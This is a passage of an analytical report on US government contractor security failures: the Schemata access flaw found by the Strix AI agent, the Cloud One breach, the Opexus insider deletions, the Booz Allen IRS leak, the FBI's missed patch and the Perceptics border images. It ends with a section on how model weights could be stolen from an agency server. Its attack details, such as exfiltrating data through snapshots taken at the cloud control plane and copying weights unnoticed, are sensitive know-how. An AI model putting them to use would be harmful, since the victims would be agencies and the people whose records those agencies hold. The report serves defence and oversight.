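If the developers leave out the last two steps, anyone with a valid login can retrieve every customer's records. Ordinary users are unlikely to notice, because the pages they use may never request the full list.

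The researchers who found this fault at Schemata develop Strix, an autonomous, open-source AI agent that looks for security holes. In Strix's *Securing a DoD Contractor* (2026), they explain that they expected a defense contractor to have strict access limits and so to be a useful test of their latest version. They don't mention an invitation from the company. The agent logged in with an ordinary account, watched the traffic between the browser and the server, and recorded the addresses that the site's own code used. It then requested the most valuable lists with the same login, and the server returned them for the whole platform.

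The user list contained names, email addresses, course enrollments and the bases where US service members were stationed. Other lists held course information and direct links to hundreds of training manuals in Amazon's cloud storage. One 3D course for naval maintenance staff included documents with a confidentiality notice, and another course contained Army field manuals on handling and arming explosive ordnance. Some field manuals are public, so their presence alone does not show that the material was sensitive. The risk from the personal records is clearer, because a name and email address linked to a base and an ordnance course are enough to write a convincing fraudulent message and reveal what the recipient probably does.

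Strix also found the server accepted changes through some of these addresses. The researchers think an attacker could have edited or deleted courses, but they do not claim to have tried. In a course on explosives, editing would have been worse than theft, because students would have had no reason to doubt a wrong step in an arming sequence.

The researchers do not explain how they obtained their ordinary account, and the size of the exposure depends on it. If anyone could register, the records were open to the whole internet. If Schemata gave accounts only to customers, the records were open to those customers and to anyone who stole one of their passwords. Without separation between customers, each one depends on how well all the others protect their logins. Suppose 1 account in 100 is compromised each year. On a platform with proper separation, a unit with 50 accounts has about a 40% chance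 each year that an outsider gets into its records. On an unseparated platform with 500 accounts in total, the chance is above 99%, and the unit can barely reduce it by guarding its own passwords.

Developers can separate customers' records at several levels. The cheapest way is a filter in the application, but this fails if a programmer forgets it on one of perhaps hundreds of addresses. Developers can instead have the database apply the rule to every query, so a forgotten filter doesn't expose other customers' records. A vendor can also give each customer a separate database with its own encryption key, which costs more to run but limits most mistakes to one customer. To test any of these designs, a tester creates accounts in two organizations and uses one to request the other's records. A program can repeat this before every release. An AI assistant shared by several agencies needs the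 same test, because its document index and log of past conversations are also shared stores of records.

#### The 150 days from report to repair

Strix first contacted Schemata on December 2, 2025. Schemata's chief executive replied that he would love to hear what the flaw was, but assumed that the researchers wanted payment. They answered the same day that they did not, and asked where to send the details. From December 8 to 29 they sent several more emails, calling the flaw critical and asking again where to send the details. On January 27 they confirmed that the flaw was still there. On May 1, 2026, they wrote that they were about to publish. Schemata then acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, 150 days after the first message, and Strix published its account on May 3.

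Schemata said in a statement on its website that it fixed the flaw on the same day that it received "actionable details" and had confirmed that the researcher appeared to be legitimate. This is compatible with Strix's account. Strix says it spent December asking for a suitable channel, so Schemata may not have had the technical details until May. Suspicion on the first day was reasonable, because strangers who offer unnamed flaws are sometimes running a scam, but it does not explain why Strix waited five months without being told where to send a report. If Schemata had published an address for security reports and monitored it, the delay would probably have been only days.

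Schemata also said it had no evidence that any third party had used the flaw to reach customer data. The reliability of that statement depends on what its logs recorded. An attacker who copied Strix's method would have sent well-formed requests from a valid account, which look like normal use unless the log records which organization's data each request returned. Strix advised customers to ask Schemata whether it had reviewed its access logs, how long the data had been exposed and whether it had notified the people affected.

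Strix thought Schemata probably had a duty to report the exposure to the Defense Department, citing CMMC, the department's program for checking contractors' networks, and the standard contract clause for firms that hold CUI. Such reports go to the department's Cyber Crime Center. Schemata said it was in contact with government authorities, and the center did not respond to CyberScoop. It is not public whether any of the exposed material was CUI. Strix found the flaw by testing a live product, and a review that looks mainly at a contractor's office network could miss it.

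### Cloud One

The Air Force started Cloud One, its main cloud platform, in 2017 to bring applications together on the clouds of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. It hosts pay, personnel, maintenance and logistics systems. It also hosts a system that tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations, and Cloud-Based Command and Control, which combines air defense radar data from across North America. On November 27, 2026, Reuters reported that hackers had breached Cloud One (The Straits Times, *Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform*, 2026).

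Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters about the breach, and two of them said it was discovered "within the past month or so" during an upgrade of the platform. One source said the intruders exploited a software vulnerability to reach the control plane. Reuters could not identify the vulnerability or the hackers, or determine how far they got or whether they took any data. DefenseScoop's *Cyber experts call for accountability following Cloud One breach* (2026) reported that, as of December 4, the attackers were still unknown and the Air Force had confirmed nothing.

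#### What control of the control plane allows

Reuters' source compared the control plane to a universal remote. *Air Force Cloud One Breach* (Rees, 2026) says such a layer typically governs identities and permissions, network rules, software updates, encryption keys and logging settings. An intruder with enough rights there can steal an application's data by taking a snapshot of the disk beneath its database, a routine backup operation, and copying the snapshot to an outside account. Encryption may not prevent this, because the platform's key service decrypts data for any account with the right permission, and the intruder may be able to grant that permission. Model weights on such a platform would be as easy to copy as any other file, although public accounts of the breach do not mention AI models.

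The intruder can also make lasting changes, such as creating an administrator account that looks much like the hundreds already there, or adding code to the update process that reaches the applications as if their own developers had written it. These are general capabilities of a control plane, and Reuters did not establish that the hackers used any of them. Its source said that in theory they could have checked the status of military aircraft or the movement of spare parts.

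The disruption Reuters described is what one would expect from defenders who no longer trust this layer. According to its sources, the Air Force paused the transfer of back-office applications to Cloud One, some users lost their administrator rights, and the platform blocked updates to applications already running on it. Freezing updates is a sensible precaution if an intruder may have tampered with the update process. But the freeze also kept staff from installing security fixes just after the technology industry had disclosed a new batch of serious flaws, so an attacker can do harm just by making a control plane's owners afraid to use it.

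Every application on the platform shared this problem because application owners inherit Cloud One's security measures. The four commercial hosts provide another layer underneath, and Rees found no report that hackers had breached any of them. The hosts' impact level approvals cover only their own services, not the layer that the Air Force and its contractors built on top.

#### How bad it was, and when it began

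A person familiar with the incident gave the Associated Press a much milder account, reported in KSL's *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system*. This person dated the intrusion to early 2026 and called it a "minor nuisance". The person also said that it had not affected any classified or mission-critical system and that the Pentagon's Cyber Defense Command had already mitigated the threat. An unnamed US official told NBC News that the attack could have exposed sensitive military information, according to Inquisitr's *Hackers breach Air Force's Cloud One, sources tell Reuters* (2026). A Defense Department official told AFP that the department's systems were "safe, secure", but did not specifically deny the breach.

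The milder account may be right, because classified military systems normally run on separate networks, and an intrusion into the unclassified part of a cloud would not reach them directly. But that account rests on one anonymous source, and the White House's National Security Council and Homeland Security Council were still investigating. Reuters also reported that investigators had called in Cyber Command to assess the damage. The intruders may have been able to change the logs, which would make it difficult to establish what they did not touch.

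Taylar Rajic of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, was not reassured. She asked DefenseScoop how well the military protects its classified systems if hackers reached the less important data so easily. A flaw in one platform is weak evidence about the defenses of another, but her other point is stronger. Personnel and logistics records are useful to an adversary even if they are all unclassified, because someone who can see where spare parts and munitions are going can often infer what a force is preparing to do.

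The longer intruders go unnoticed, the more they can copy. If they entered in the first three months of 2026 and the upgrade team found them in late October or November, they had access for seven to eleven months. Inquisitr also cites a Federal News Network report that contractors found the hack earlier in the year, during maintenance, which would shorten that period.

Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's chief software officer until 2021, told DefenseScoop that the service should detect such intrusions in minutes. He has a stake in the argument, since he set security rules for Cloud One, continuous monitoring among them, and says the Air Force has not kept them up, but his point about the detection gap is hard to dispute. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that systems should be able to withstand a breach and recover quickly, but noted that recovery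 cannot begin until somebody notices the attack. In 2023, Cloud One's leadership publicly claimed a "100% success rate" in repelling attempts to get in, but that figure can only cover the attempts that somebody noticed.

Two known measures would have improved the odds of noticing the intruders. The first is to send logs to a separate system that the platform's administrators cannot alter, which preserves a record even if an intruder takes over the control plane. The second is to compare every account, permission and network rule with an approved list each day, much like the check that would have exposed the Mythos group. It is not public whether Cloud One had these measures, or what the upgrade team saw that revealed the intruders.

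#### The change of prime contractor

Leidos replaced SAIC as the prime contractor for Cloud One. It won the work in December 2025 against ten other offers, according to Washington Technology's *Leidos wins $455M Air Force cloud architecture job* (2025). The order covers the platform's architecture and shared services and is worth up to $454.9 million through October 2031, Collins (2025) reports. In March 2026 Leidos announced that it would modernize the platform and improve its security, in a statement that ASDNews (2026) carried. A company spokesperson told DefenseScoop that Leidos took over as prime contractor in May, though Reuters reported that the change happened in 2025.

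If the Associated Press's source has the date right, the hackers got in while SAIC was still the prime contractor and Leidos was preparing to replace it. A handover makes any system harder to secure, because engineers from both firms may need administrator accounts and an intruder's account is easier to overlook among many new ones. However, no public evidence connects the handover to the intrusion, and the hackers reportedly got in through a software flaw.

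Whether a contractor was at fault depends largely on whether a fix for that flaw was already available. If the software's maker had published one, whoever was responsible for installing it on Cloud One left the platform open. If nobody knew of the flaw, neither SAIC nor Leidos could have patched it, and the fair criticism would be that the intruders went unnoticed for months. Leidos referred questions to the Air Force, and SAIC declined to comment to DefenseScoop. Contractors may also deserve some credit, since Federal News Network reported that contractors discovered the hack.

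### Who found each fault, and how late

| | Army prototype | Schemata | Cloud One |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who found it | An Army review | Outside researchers with an AI tool | A team working on the platform |
| Stage of the system | Prototype, before the division-level test | In use, with service members' records on it | In use, with scores of applications on it |
| Time to repair or discovery | Days or weeks for most faults, according to the Army | 150 days from first report to repair | Up to about eleven months to discovery, if the intruders entered in early 2026 |
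| Known intruder | None | None, according to the company | Yes, unidentified |
| Where the fault lay | The integrated system and third-party applications | The vendor's own code | Not publicly known |
| How the public learned | An internal memo that reached reporters | The researchers' own publication | Anonymous sources |

The Army prototype's flaws were at least as basic as Schemata's, and the system was far more sensitive. They did less harm, as far as anyone knows, because an official with the authority to block the system examined it before a division depended on it. The Defense Department had the same opportunity to examine Schemata's system, and a test with two accounts would have taken an afternoon. Small contracts attract less scrutiny than a $100 million prototype, although a contract's size is a poor guide to how sensitive the data is.

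A review before deployment would have helped Cloud One less, because new flaws emerge later in software that seemed sound. A platform in service therefore needs people who look for intruders continuously. Chaillan and Rajic both thought the hackers probably did not need AI for this kind of attack. But automated tools shorten the time an agency can safely leave a flaw unfixed. Strix's developers say people use it for thousands of scans a day, and attackers can download the code for free. An AI agent found Schemata's flaw on its first attempt, and a similar flaw is unlikely to go unnoticed for another five months.

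None of these cases became public through an official announcement. Palantir's shares fell by more than 7% on the day Reuters reported on the Army memo, and that kind of loss gives companies a reason to keep such reviews private. The Air Force still declines to discuss Cloud One. Any public count of contractor breaches and near misses in defense is therefore likely to be too low. It is also not publicly known whether anyone has told the service members whose names and bases Schemata's server would have sent to any user who requested them.

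## Civilian agencies: Opexus, Booz Allen and Accenture

The military cases began with faults in software or design, but someone whose job includes an account on a sound system can also expose its data. In three cases at US civilian agencies, that person worked for a contractor. A software firm dismissed two engineers and left one of them logged in, a consulting firm's employee copied tax returns, and a contract worker at the FBI did not install a security fix.

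### Two engineers at Opexus

Opexus, a software firm in Washington, handles sensitive records for nearly every federal agency, according to Bloomberg News' *Hack of Contractor Was at Root of Massive Federal Data Breach*. Its eCASE software manages audits and investigations, and its FOIAXpress software processes public requests for federal records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Some agencies run the software on their own servers. Others, including the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), kept data on Opexus's servers in Virginia, according to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2026).

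Opexus hired Muneeb Akhter as an engineer in October 2023 and his twin brother Sohaib in March 2024. Both had pleaded guilty in 2015 to conspiring to hack the State Department, where Sohaib had worked in IT support for another contractor. Sohaib had taken passport and visa records, including those of a federal agent who was investigating him. The brothers had also planned to install a device that would give them remote access to the department's systems, so they could make and sell false passports and visas. The court sentenced Muneeb to three years and three months in prison and Sohaib to two years.

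Opexus says it ran a background check on each man covering the previous seven years, according to CyberScoop's *Opexus claims background checks missed red flags on twins*. The guilty pleas were just over eight years old when it hired Muneeb and almost nine when it hired Sohaib. An online search for either name would have found them. A closer look at Muneeb's work history should also have raised questions, since he had probably spent part of those seven years in prison. Opexus has since extended its standard check to ten years, which would have caught the twins' convictions in 2023. But the convictions were more than ten years old by December 2025, when the firm described the change, so the new check might have missed them.

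Opexus wanted Sohaib to work with the inspector general of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a job that would have given him open access to bank data, so the FDIC required its own background check. FDIC officials found the brothers' convictions and warned Opexus's chief information security officer, five people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. None of the accounts mentions a warning to the IRS, DHS or Opexus's other customers, whose data the brothers could still reach until Opexus acted.

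Another agency may have had the same chance earlier. According to the indictment, Muneeb later drove to Texas with a federal identity card of the kind agencies issue to employees and contractors' staff, normally after a background investigation. The indictment does not name the agency or the person on the card. If the card was Muneeb's, at least one agency had either missed his convictions or accepted them.

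#### February 18, 2025

Opexus dismissed both men in a video meeting. It closed Sohaib's account but left Muneeb's open. The indictment gives approximate times for what happened next.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 4:50 p.m. | Opexus dismisses the brothers and disables Sohaib's network connection and Windows account |
| 4:55 p.m. | Sohaib tries to log in and fails; Muneeb connects and tells him so |
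| 4:56 p.m. | Muneeb locks other users out of an agency's database and deletes it |
| 4:58 p.m. | He deletes a DHS database that was in daily use |
| 4:59 p.m. | He asks an AI tool how to clear the system logs |
| 5:52 p.m. | By now he has deleted about 96 databases |
| 6:22 to 6:28 p.m. | He copies 1,805 files from his work laptop to a USB drive |

That is roughly one database every 35 seconds for almost an hour. Companies usually disable all of an employee's accounts before or during a dismissal, because angry people can do damage in the first minutes. Opexus did this for only one of the brothers. Few engineers have a reason to delete dozens of live databases in an afternoon, and despite this mistake, a rule requiring a colleague to approve each deletion would have stopped Muneeb at the first one.

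That evening Sohaib emailed dozens of federal employees. He claimed that Opexus employed many people without clearances and that all of them used the same username and password for the databases. He had a strong motive to hurt the firm, and the FBI's inquiry into the claims has produced no public result. If he was right about the password, closing an employee's account would not necessarily have ended that person's access to the databases.

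#### What the agencies lost

The deleted databases held FOIA records and sensitive investigative files. Several agencies told FOIA requesters that the agencies had lost everything submitted in the four days starting February 14. This suggests that the newest usable backup dated from about then. At the Export-Import Bank, the outage affected all requests submitted between February 18 and March 18. Opexus says it helped its customers restore their data, but it acknowledged in its own report that some of the loss was permanent.

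The stolen copies did harm for longer. The 1,805 files belonged to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which handles workplace discrimination complaints. Muneeb also took IRS data, including tax information on at least 450 people and at least 100 confidential reports on weaknesses in how other agencies protect tax information. He had about 5,400 email addresses and passwords from Opexus's network, which he tried on other websites. He got into hundreds of email accounts because many people reuse passwords. He booked a flight with a victim's airline miles in December 2025, about eight months after agents had seized the brothers' devices.

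The design of the EEOC's complaint portal, which Opexus maintained, was partly to blame for the stolen passwords. On February 1, more than two weeks before the dismissal, Muneeb asked his brother for the password of someone who had filed a complaint. Sohaib found it with a database query, according to the Department of Justice's *Federal Jury Convicts Virgina Man*. A well-designed login system stores only a hash, a scrambled value that can be used to check a password but can't easily be turned back into it. If the portal had stored only hashes, the query would not have returned a password that could be used to log in to someone's email account.

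#### Two investigations and a prosecution

Opexus wrote one report, and lawyers hired Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, to write another. The Opexus report found that the brothers had kept administrative access during their dismissal. Mandiant counted more than 30 deleted databases, about a third of the number that prosecutors later gave, and found no sign of malicious activity beyond this incident. It therefore seems to have missed the password lookup on February 1, which is understandable because an engineer's query on a database he was paid to maintain looks like ordinary work.

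Security experts at one of the affected agencies reviewed Mandiant's findings and objected to an email in which Opexus had told customers there was no evidence that the former employees had taken sensitive customer information, although Mandiant had found the copying to the USB drive. Opexus may have written the email before Mandiant reported, but customers had no logs of their own to check it against because Opexus owned the servers. The same experts compared the brothers' tactics to those of state-sponsored hackers. That comparison seems to overstate the brothers' skill, since they had to ask an AI tool for some of the commands.

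Agents arrested the twins in December 2025. Muneeb pleaded guilty on April 15, 2026, to two counts of computer fraud and two of wire fraud, according to the Department of Justice's *United States vs. Muneeb Akhter and Sohaib Akhter*. In May a jury convicted Sohaib of password trafficking, illegal possession of firearms and conspiracy to commit computer fraud. He faces up to 21 years in prison. The court had scheduled his sentencing for September 9, but in July the department's case page listed only one upcoming hearing, a sentencing on December 16. No sentence for either brother appears to be public as of early December 2026.

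Opexus held a federal security certification throughout. The Senate HELP Committee's *Chair Cassidy Seeks Answers on Opexus Cyber Breach, Calls for More Safeguards* reproduces a letter from early 2026 in which Senator Bill Cassidy asked the firm to explain its hiring. He noted that the certification, under the FedRAMP program for cloud services, requires a policy for screening staff. Opexus apparently had such a policy and followed it, so an assessor who checked only whether the policy existed would have passed the firm.

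### Charles Littlejohn and the IRS

Prosecutors said that Charles Littlejohn sought contract work at the IRS in 2017 to steal Donald Trump's tax records, according to Security Management's *Treasury Department Cancels Booz Allen Contracts, Citing Past Insider Threat Incident*. A longer background check would probably not have stopped him, because an intention like that leaves nothing for a screener to find.

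Littlejohn worked at the IRS for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm, from 2018. He looked up returns in an IRS database, using broad search terms to hide whose returns he wanted, and saved the results on several personal devices, including an iPod. He gave one set to The New York Times, which published articles on Trump's taxes in September 2020. He gave another, covering thousands of the country's richest people, to ProPublica, which published more than 50 articles. When his work on the contract ended in 2021, he deleted almost every file in his profile before the laptop went back to the IRS. The IRS has said that about 406,000 taxpayers were affected. Littlejohn pleaded guilty to one count of disclosing tax information without authorization and was sentenced to five years in prison. He was appealing the sentence when Treasury acted against Booz Allen.

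On January 26, 2026, Treasury announced that it had canceled all 31 of its contracts with Booz Allen, worth $4.8 million a year and $21 million in all. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the firm "failed to implement adequate safeguards to protect sensitive data", including taxpayer information it could access through its IRS contracts. Booz Allen replied that the crime took place on government systems, that it stores no taxpayer data, and that it "has no ability to monitor activity on government networks".

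#### Who could have noticed

Treasury did not say publicly which safeguards it had in mind. Almost all the safeguards that might have caught Littlejohn in the act were at the IRS. It owned the database, so it could have recorded each search and flagged an employee whose searches pulled up far more tax returns than those of colleagues in the same job. It also issued his laptop and could have blocked personal storage devices. When the laptop came back with its profile emptied, the IRS was the first organization that could have asked why. Treasury's records show that it received an order on January 6, 2020, to create an insider threat program, more than a year after Littlejohn had started. The IRS may have had some monitoring before that, but it did not stop him.

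Booz Allen had fewer ways to detect what he was doing. It chose him, trained him and supervised his work. A manager who knew his assignments could have judged whether he needed to run a given search, but only after seeing the search. The firm could also have watched for changes in his behavior, although nothing public suggests that he showed any. On these facts, the firm's defense is mostly right, and Treasury's charge applies more to its own agency than to Booz Allen.

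The firm's record makes the defense harder to accept in full. Edward Snowden was working for Booz Allen when he took classified documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. Three years later, after another of its employees at the agency was arrested, the firm hired a former FBI director to review its security, as Michelle Toh (2016) reported in *Booz Allen Is Reviewing Its Security*. In both cases, too, the government owned the systems. A firm that places thousands of people inside agencies will have more bad cases than a small one with equally careful hiring, so three in a decade don't prove that its vetting was poor, but they were reason enough for the firm to press its customers for reports on what its staff did on their networks.

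The cancellation came more than five years after the thefts, and Fortune (2026) describes it as part of the Trump administration's efforts to take revenge on perceived enemies. Booz Allen kept extensive contracts with the Defense Department, DHS and intelligence agencies, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the firm cannot be trusted with sensitive data. Its shares fell by as much as 12.6% on the day of the cancellation, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Treasury Says It's Canceled Booz Allen Hamilton Contracts* (2026), a loss in market value far larger than the canceled contracts were worth. Other contractors now have a strong incentive to supervise staff more closely, but they still cannot see the searches their staff run on an IRS database.

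The fault lay in Opexus's own servers and accounts. The Department of Health and Human Services considered canceling the firm's contract, according to Bloomberg, but a year after the deletions Cassidy's letter still described Opexus as certified.

### The missed patch at the FBI

In September 2026 the hacking group ShinyHunters said it had broken into the FBI's jobs site. On October 5 the bureau removed an employee of its contractor Accenture, a consulting and technology firm, over the breach, according to *Exclusive-Accenture contractor removed from FBI following damaging data breach, sources say* (Winter and Satter, 2026). The FBI did not name the firm or the software involved, but two people familiar with the matter told the reporters that they were Accenture and PeopleSoft, Oracle's software for personnel records.

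The intruders exposed sensitive personal details of thousands of FBI employees. According to Kanchwala, in *Accenture Contractor Removed By FBI After Oracle PeopleSoft Breach Exposed Employee Data*, the data reportedly included employees' roles, the addresses of operatives and medical records. DiMolfetta (2026), in *FBI removes Accenture contractor after missed security patch led to breach*, writes more cautiously that the intrusion "may have exposed" sensitive information. If the addresses did leak, the consequences are worse than for most employers, because FBI agents investigate violent criminals and foreign spies, and moving home is harder than changing a password.

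Brett Leatherman, head of the FBI's cyber division, said the cause was a security failure on a platform managed by a third party. He said a contractor had not installed a patch issued specifically to secure it. Accenture said it was proud to support the FBI's mission and would continue to do so, but it did not answer questions about the worker or the patch, so the public has only the FBI's account.

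That version blames one person, but it can't be fully tested because the FBI has not said when the patch came out, whether the worker had a deadline, or whether anyone at Accenture was supposed to confirm the installation. An organization that relies on one person to remember critical updates will eventually miss one. The usual protection is an automatic scan that compares the installed version of every program with the latest one and reports any differences to a second person. The FBI could have required such reports from Accenture or run the scan itself. GAO noted in its review of cloud systems that an agency's security duties extend to systems that others run for it.

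There may also have been time to catch the omission. Google Cloud traces a ShinyHunters campaign against Oracle software to servers that the attackers set up on May 27, 2026. Universities and colleges made up 68% of the organizations concerned. Several organizations blocked the attacks or fixed the flaws in time, but others found their data on the group's leak site. Nobody has confirmed that the hackers used the same flaw at the FBI. If they did, they stole the bureau's data more than three months into the campaign.

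Accenture's staff could also expose its customers' systems through the firm's own code, because engineers who look after a customer's system often keep its keys in their employer's code, where the customer can't see them. In July 2026 Accenture confirmed a separate breach after a hacker offered 35 gigabytes of its source code for sale, according to TechRadar's *Accenture confirms breach after hacker steals 35GB of source code*. The hacker claimed that the archive included cloud access keys, but this remains unverified. Accenture called the breach an isolated matter and said it had fixed the source of the breach. No public evidence connects it with the FBI.

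### Who knows the worker and who sees the logs

Littlejohn's case is the clearest example of how most government IT work divides responsibility for a worker between contractor and agency. The contractor recruits and pays the person, assigns their tasks and is the first to know when they are about to leave. The agency owns the system, grants the account and keeps the record of what the person does with it. Because neither holds both the task assignments and the activity records, neither can easily tell whether a particular search or copy is part of the job.

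The arrangement was different in the other two cases.

| | Opexus | IRS | FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who employed the worker | Opexus | Booz Allen | Accenture supplied the worker, according to Reuters' sources |
| Who ran the system | Opexus, for data it hosted | The IRS | A third party, for the FBI |
| Who could see the activity | Opexus | The IRS | Not public |
| What the agency could have done | Run its own check, as the FDIC did | Flag unusual searches and block personal devices | Confirm that the patch was in place |

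Opexus had both halves of the information and still failed, while its customers had neither, so handing everything to the contractor doesn't solve the problem. The agencies that ran Opexus's software on their own servers were less exposed, because the deletions that prosecutors describe affected databases on the firm's machines.

Few organizations combine the two kinds of information even about their own employees. In a 2025 Cybersecurity Insiders survey of 635 security professionals, cited by Security Management, only 21% of organizations made extensive use of personnel signals, such as financial stress, to look for insider threats. Only 23% of respondents were strongly confident that they could detect such a threat before it did damage. Respondents blamed inadequate tools, small budgets and privacy concerns. The privacy concern is stronger when an employer has to pass the signals to a government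 agency, since a worker might reasonably object if, for example, Booz Allen told the IRS about his debts.

A contract can require much less intrusive exchanges of information. The contractor can tell the agency about a planned dismissal before it tells the worker, so that the agency can close the account first. The agency can send the worker's manager a regular summary of how many records the worker opened, without naming any taxpayers. A manager who saw that one analyst had pulled thousands of returns in a quiet month could at least have asked him about it. A third rule would require an agency that finds a disqualifying record to tell the worker's other government customers as well as the employer, so that 45 agencies would not each have to repeat the same check.

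### The same gap on a server that holds a model

When an agency runs a model on its own machines and pays an integrator to maintain them, the integrator's engineers who do this work have privileged access, which usually extends to the weights. The agency holds the logs, and the model's developer owns the weights but may have no contract with the integrator.

An hour like Muneeb Akhter's would be ample. Assume that the weights take up 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, and that the server has a connection of 10 gigabits per second. Copying them takes

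8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. If the agency caps outgoing traffic from that server at 10 megabits per second, the same copy takes about nine days. The cap would turn a forgotten account from a disaster into something the agency could notice on Monday morning, provided that the engineer cannot lift it and cannot plug in a drive.

The engineer could also do what Littlejohn did and copy the weights while still employed. A machine reads the whole file whenever it loads the model, so if the servers reload the model 20 times a month, one extra read will not stand out in the agency's log. Someone could find it by comparing the log with the integrator's work orders, which should account for each of the 20 reloads. If the contract does not say who will make that comparison, nobody is responsible for it.

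Stealing model weights would also be harder to notice than the deletions at Opexus, because copying weights doesn't interrupt service. The Opexus deletions caused outages that agencies asked about. Deleting weights would be just as obvious, but the developer could replace them fairly easily from the original.

A missed patch would expose the same server to outsiders. An attacker who exploits an old flaw in the software that serves the model to its users may gain the same rights as the engineer. The agency can check the installed version itself with little effort, as the FBI could have done.

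The most direct remedy is to give fewer people access. An agency can require two people to approve any session that touches the weights, and can grant administrator rights for a few hours at a time, so that a forgotten account has none when its owner is dismissed. Vetting can also depend on access, and a draft standard for SL5 sorts staff into tiers. The agency should run its own background checks on the few engineers in the innermost tier, without a seven-year limit. It should also decide in advance who will tell the developer if one of them leaves on bad terms. Anthropic told the court that it has no view of its model after deployment. Under that arrangement, the developer would otherwise learn of a theft from the agency, if the agency noticed, or when a copy appeared.

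## Border systems: Perceptics and TeleMessage

Employees of Perceptics, a supplier of cameras and license plate readers, copied photographs of travelers at a Texas border crossing in 2018 and 2019. Unlike Charles Littlejohn, who took tax returns to give to reporters, they appear to have taken the data to help their employer improve a product. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the part of DHS that runs the crossing, was also a customer of TeleMessage, whose messaging app sent readable copies of officials' messages to the company's server. Hackers broke into Perceptics in 2019 and TeleMessage in 2025.

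### How the photographs left CBP's computer

Congress requires CBP to record travelers' arrivals and departures using biometrics, such as face images or fingerprints. CBP started with airports, and in 2018 it began a trial for people in cars at the Anzalduas crossing, near McAllen. Cameras photographed drivers and passengers moving at less than 20 miles an hour, and CBP tested whether its matching service could match them to pictures of recent travelers. *Review of CBP's Major Cybersecurity Incident during a 2019 Biometric Pilot* (2020), by the DHS Office of Inspector General (OIG), is the fullest account of what went wrong.

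Unisys, the prime contractor, designed and installed the system. It hired Perceptics as a subcontractor to install Perceptics cameras and maintain the equipment. On at least three dates between August 2018 and January 2019, Perceptics asked CBP's help desk for access to the site to do jobs such as replacing lenses and adjusting a sensor. CBP and Unisys approved the requests. Perceptics' staff did the work but also plugged an unencrypted USB hard drive into the computer connected to the cameras and copied the computer's images, which none of the requests covered. They took the drive back to the company's office in Knoxville, Tennessee, and uploaded the images to a Perceptics server.

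In May 2019 a hacker who had broken into Perceptics' network demanded 20 bitcoin within 72 hours. Perceptics did not pay, and the hacker put more than 9,000 files on the dark web. Perceptics admitted to Unisys that it had copied about 184,000 traveler images. CBP counted about 100,000 after removing duplicates and found 19 of them on the dark web. The whole set was on the network the hacker broke into, so the hacker may have kept or sold the rest.

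The same network held 105,000 license plate images from earlier work for CBP, along with emails, system settings and schematics for the agency's plate readers. CNN (2020) reported finding at least 50,000 American plate numbers on the dark web. Plate numbers are easier to trace to people than unnamed faces, because anyone with access to vehicle records can look up the owner.

### The contract terms and the open USB port

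DHS OIG found that CBP had passed all relevant security clauses to Unisys, which had passed them on to Perceptics, so Perceptics was contractually bound by them. Its employees had completed the required courses, including one on protecting personal information and one for users with privileged access. CBP had also produced 56 privacy documents while developing its biometric program.

Perceptics broke at least three rules. An employee who had signed the department's rules of behavior moved sensitive data to the company's network. The drive was unencrypted, although the terms allowed such data only on approved, encrypted devices. The firm also failed to report a suspected incident to the government within one hour, as required. According to JD Supra's *To Tell the Cyber Truth*, Perceptics received the ransom email on May 13 and told Unisys, the prime contractor, four days later. Unisys did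 not immediately tell CBP, which learned of the breach from a news article on May 24. Unisys was therefore responsible for most of the 11-day delay. CBP's public statement at the time said it learned of the breach on May 31, according to Claims Journal's *Customs Says Hack Exposed Traveler, License Plate Images* (2019).

For the trial, CBP had not taken the simple precautions of disabling the USB port on the computer at the crossing and encrypting the images on it. CBP replied that it had done what the rules required and disputed that its safeguards were inadequate. Its chief accountability officer, Henry Moak, blamed a subcontractor that had "disregarded the terms of their contract and normal ethical business principles", according to Nextgov's *DHS watchdog weighs in on 2019 biometrics leak* (2020). But Perceptics' chief executive, John Dalton, had written in 2019 that "we have acted within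 the scope of our contracts", according to HSToday.

Dalton's claim is hard to reconcile with the unencrypted drive, but the inspectors did not interview Perceptics or Unisys, so the public record lacks the firms' full account. CBP's reply is right about the breach of contract, but it is a weak defense. The agency is responsible for securing its systems even when a contractor supplies the equipment, and it approved the visits during which the copying took place. CBP can punish a firm under its contract for plugging in a drive, but disabling the port would have stopped the copying without anyone's cooperation.

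CBP made these changes quickly once it knew. It disabled USB connections at the site and finished the software updates needed for encryption about four months later. It then inspected equipment at four airports and a test facility, found possible weaknesses at all four airports, and drew up ten technical and three policy recommendations. One was to examine vendors' hard drives in detail instead of accepting a vendor's word that they held no images. The inspector general made three recommendations, asking CBP to carry out everything on its own list, extend the controls to every trial site, and routinely assess equipment that other companies supply. CBP agreed and asked the inspector general to close the three recommendations. In September 2020 the inspector general kept them open, partly because CBP's assessment plan did not seem to cover the biometric program specifically.

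The consequences for Perceptics were modest. CBP had Unisys end its contract with Perceptics and suspended Perceptics from federal work in June 2019, but lifted the suspension in September after the company signed a compliance agreement whose details are not public.

### Why a vendor keeps real photographs

According to documents from Unisys's own inquiry, Perceptics copied the images "to improve performance". Unisys had an interest in how the incident was described, and no public document describes exactly what Perceptics did with the images, but the motive is plausible. A camera that photographs faces through windshields has to handle glare, tinted glass, motion and darkness, and staged laboratory pictures capture only some of that. Engineers can use images from a working border lane to see where the product fails, and competitors can't buy those images.

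CBP had encouraged the same practice before. During a contract from 2008 to 2010 and a trial in 2016, it let Perceptics collect license plate images to improve the plate readers, on condition that the firm kept them for no more than one year. Perceptics kept them longer, which CBP learned only when it investigated the breach. The firm should have deleted the oldest images by 2011, eight years before the breach. Perceptics may have come to see the practice as normal because it had once had permission to take images for development. That doesn't excuse the staff, who had been trained on the rules.

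Vendors developing AI have reasons to keep such data. They need many real examples to train a model, and a fixed set of test images to check that each new version is at least as accurate as the last. A deletion deadline destroys that test set. A vendor that meets the deadline still benefits from the images if it has already trained a model on them, and the model may also carry the risk of reconstructed personal data that Toh described.

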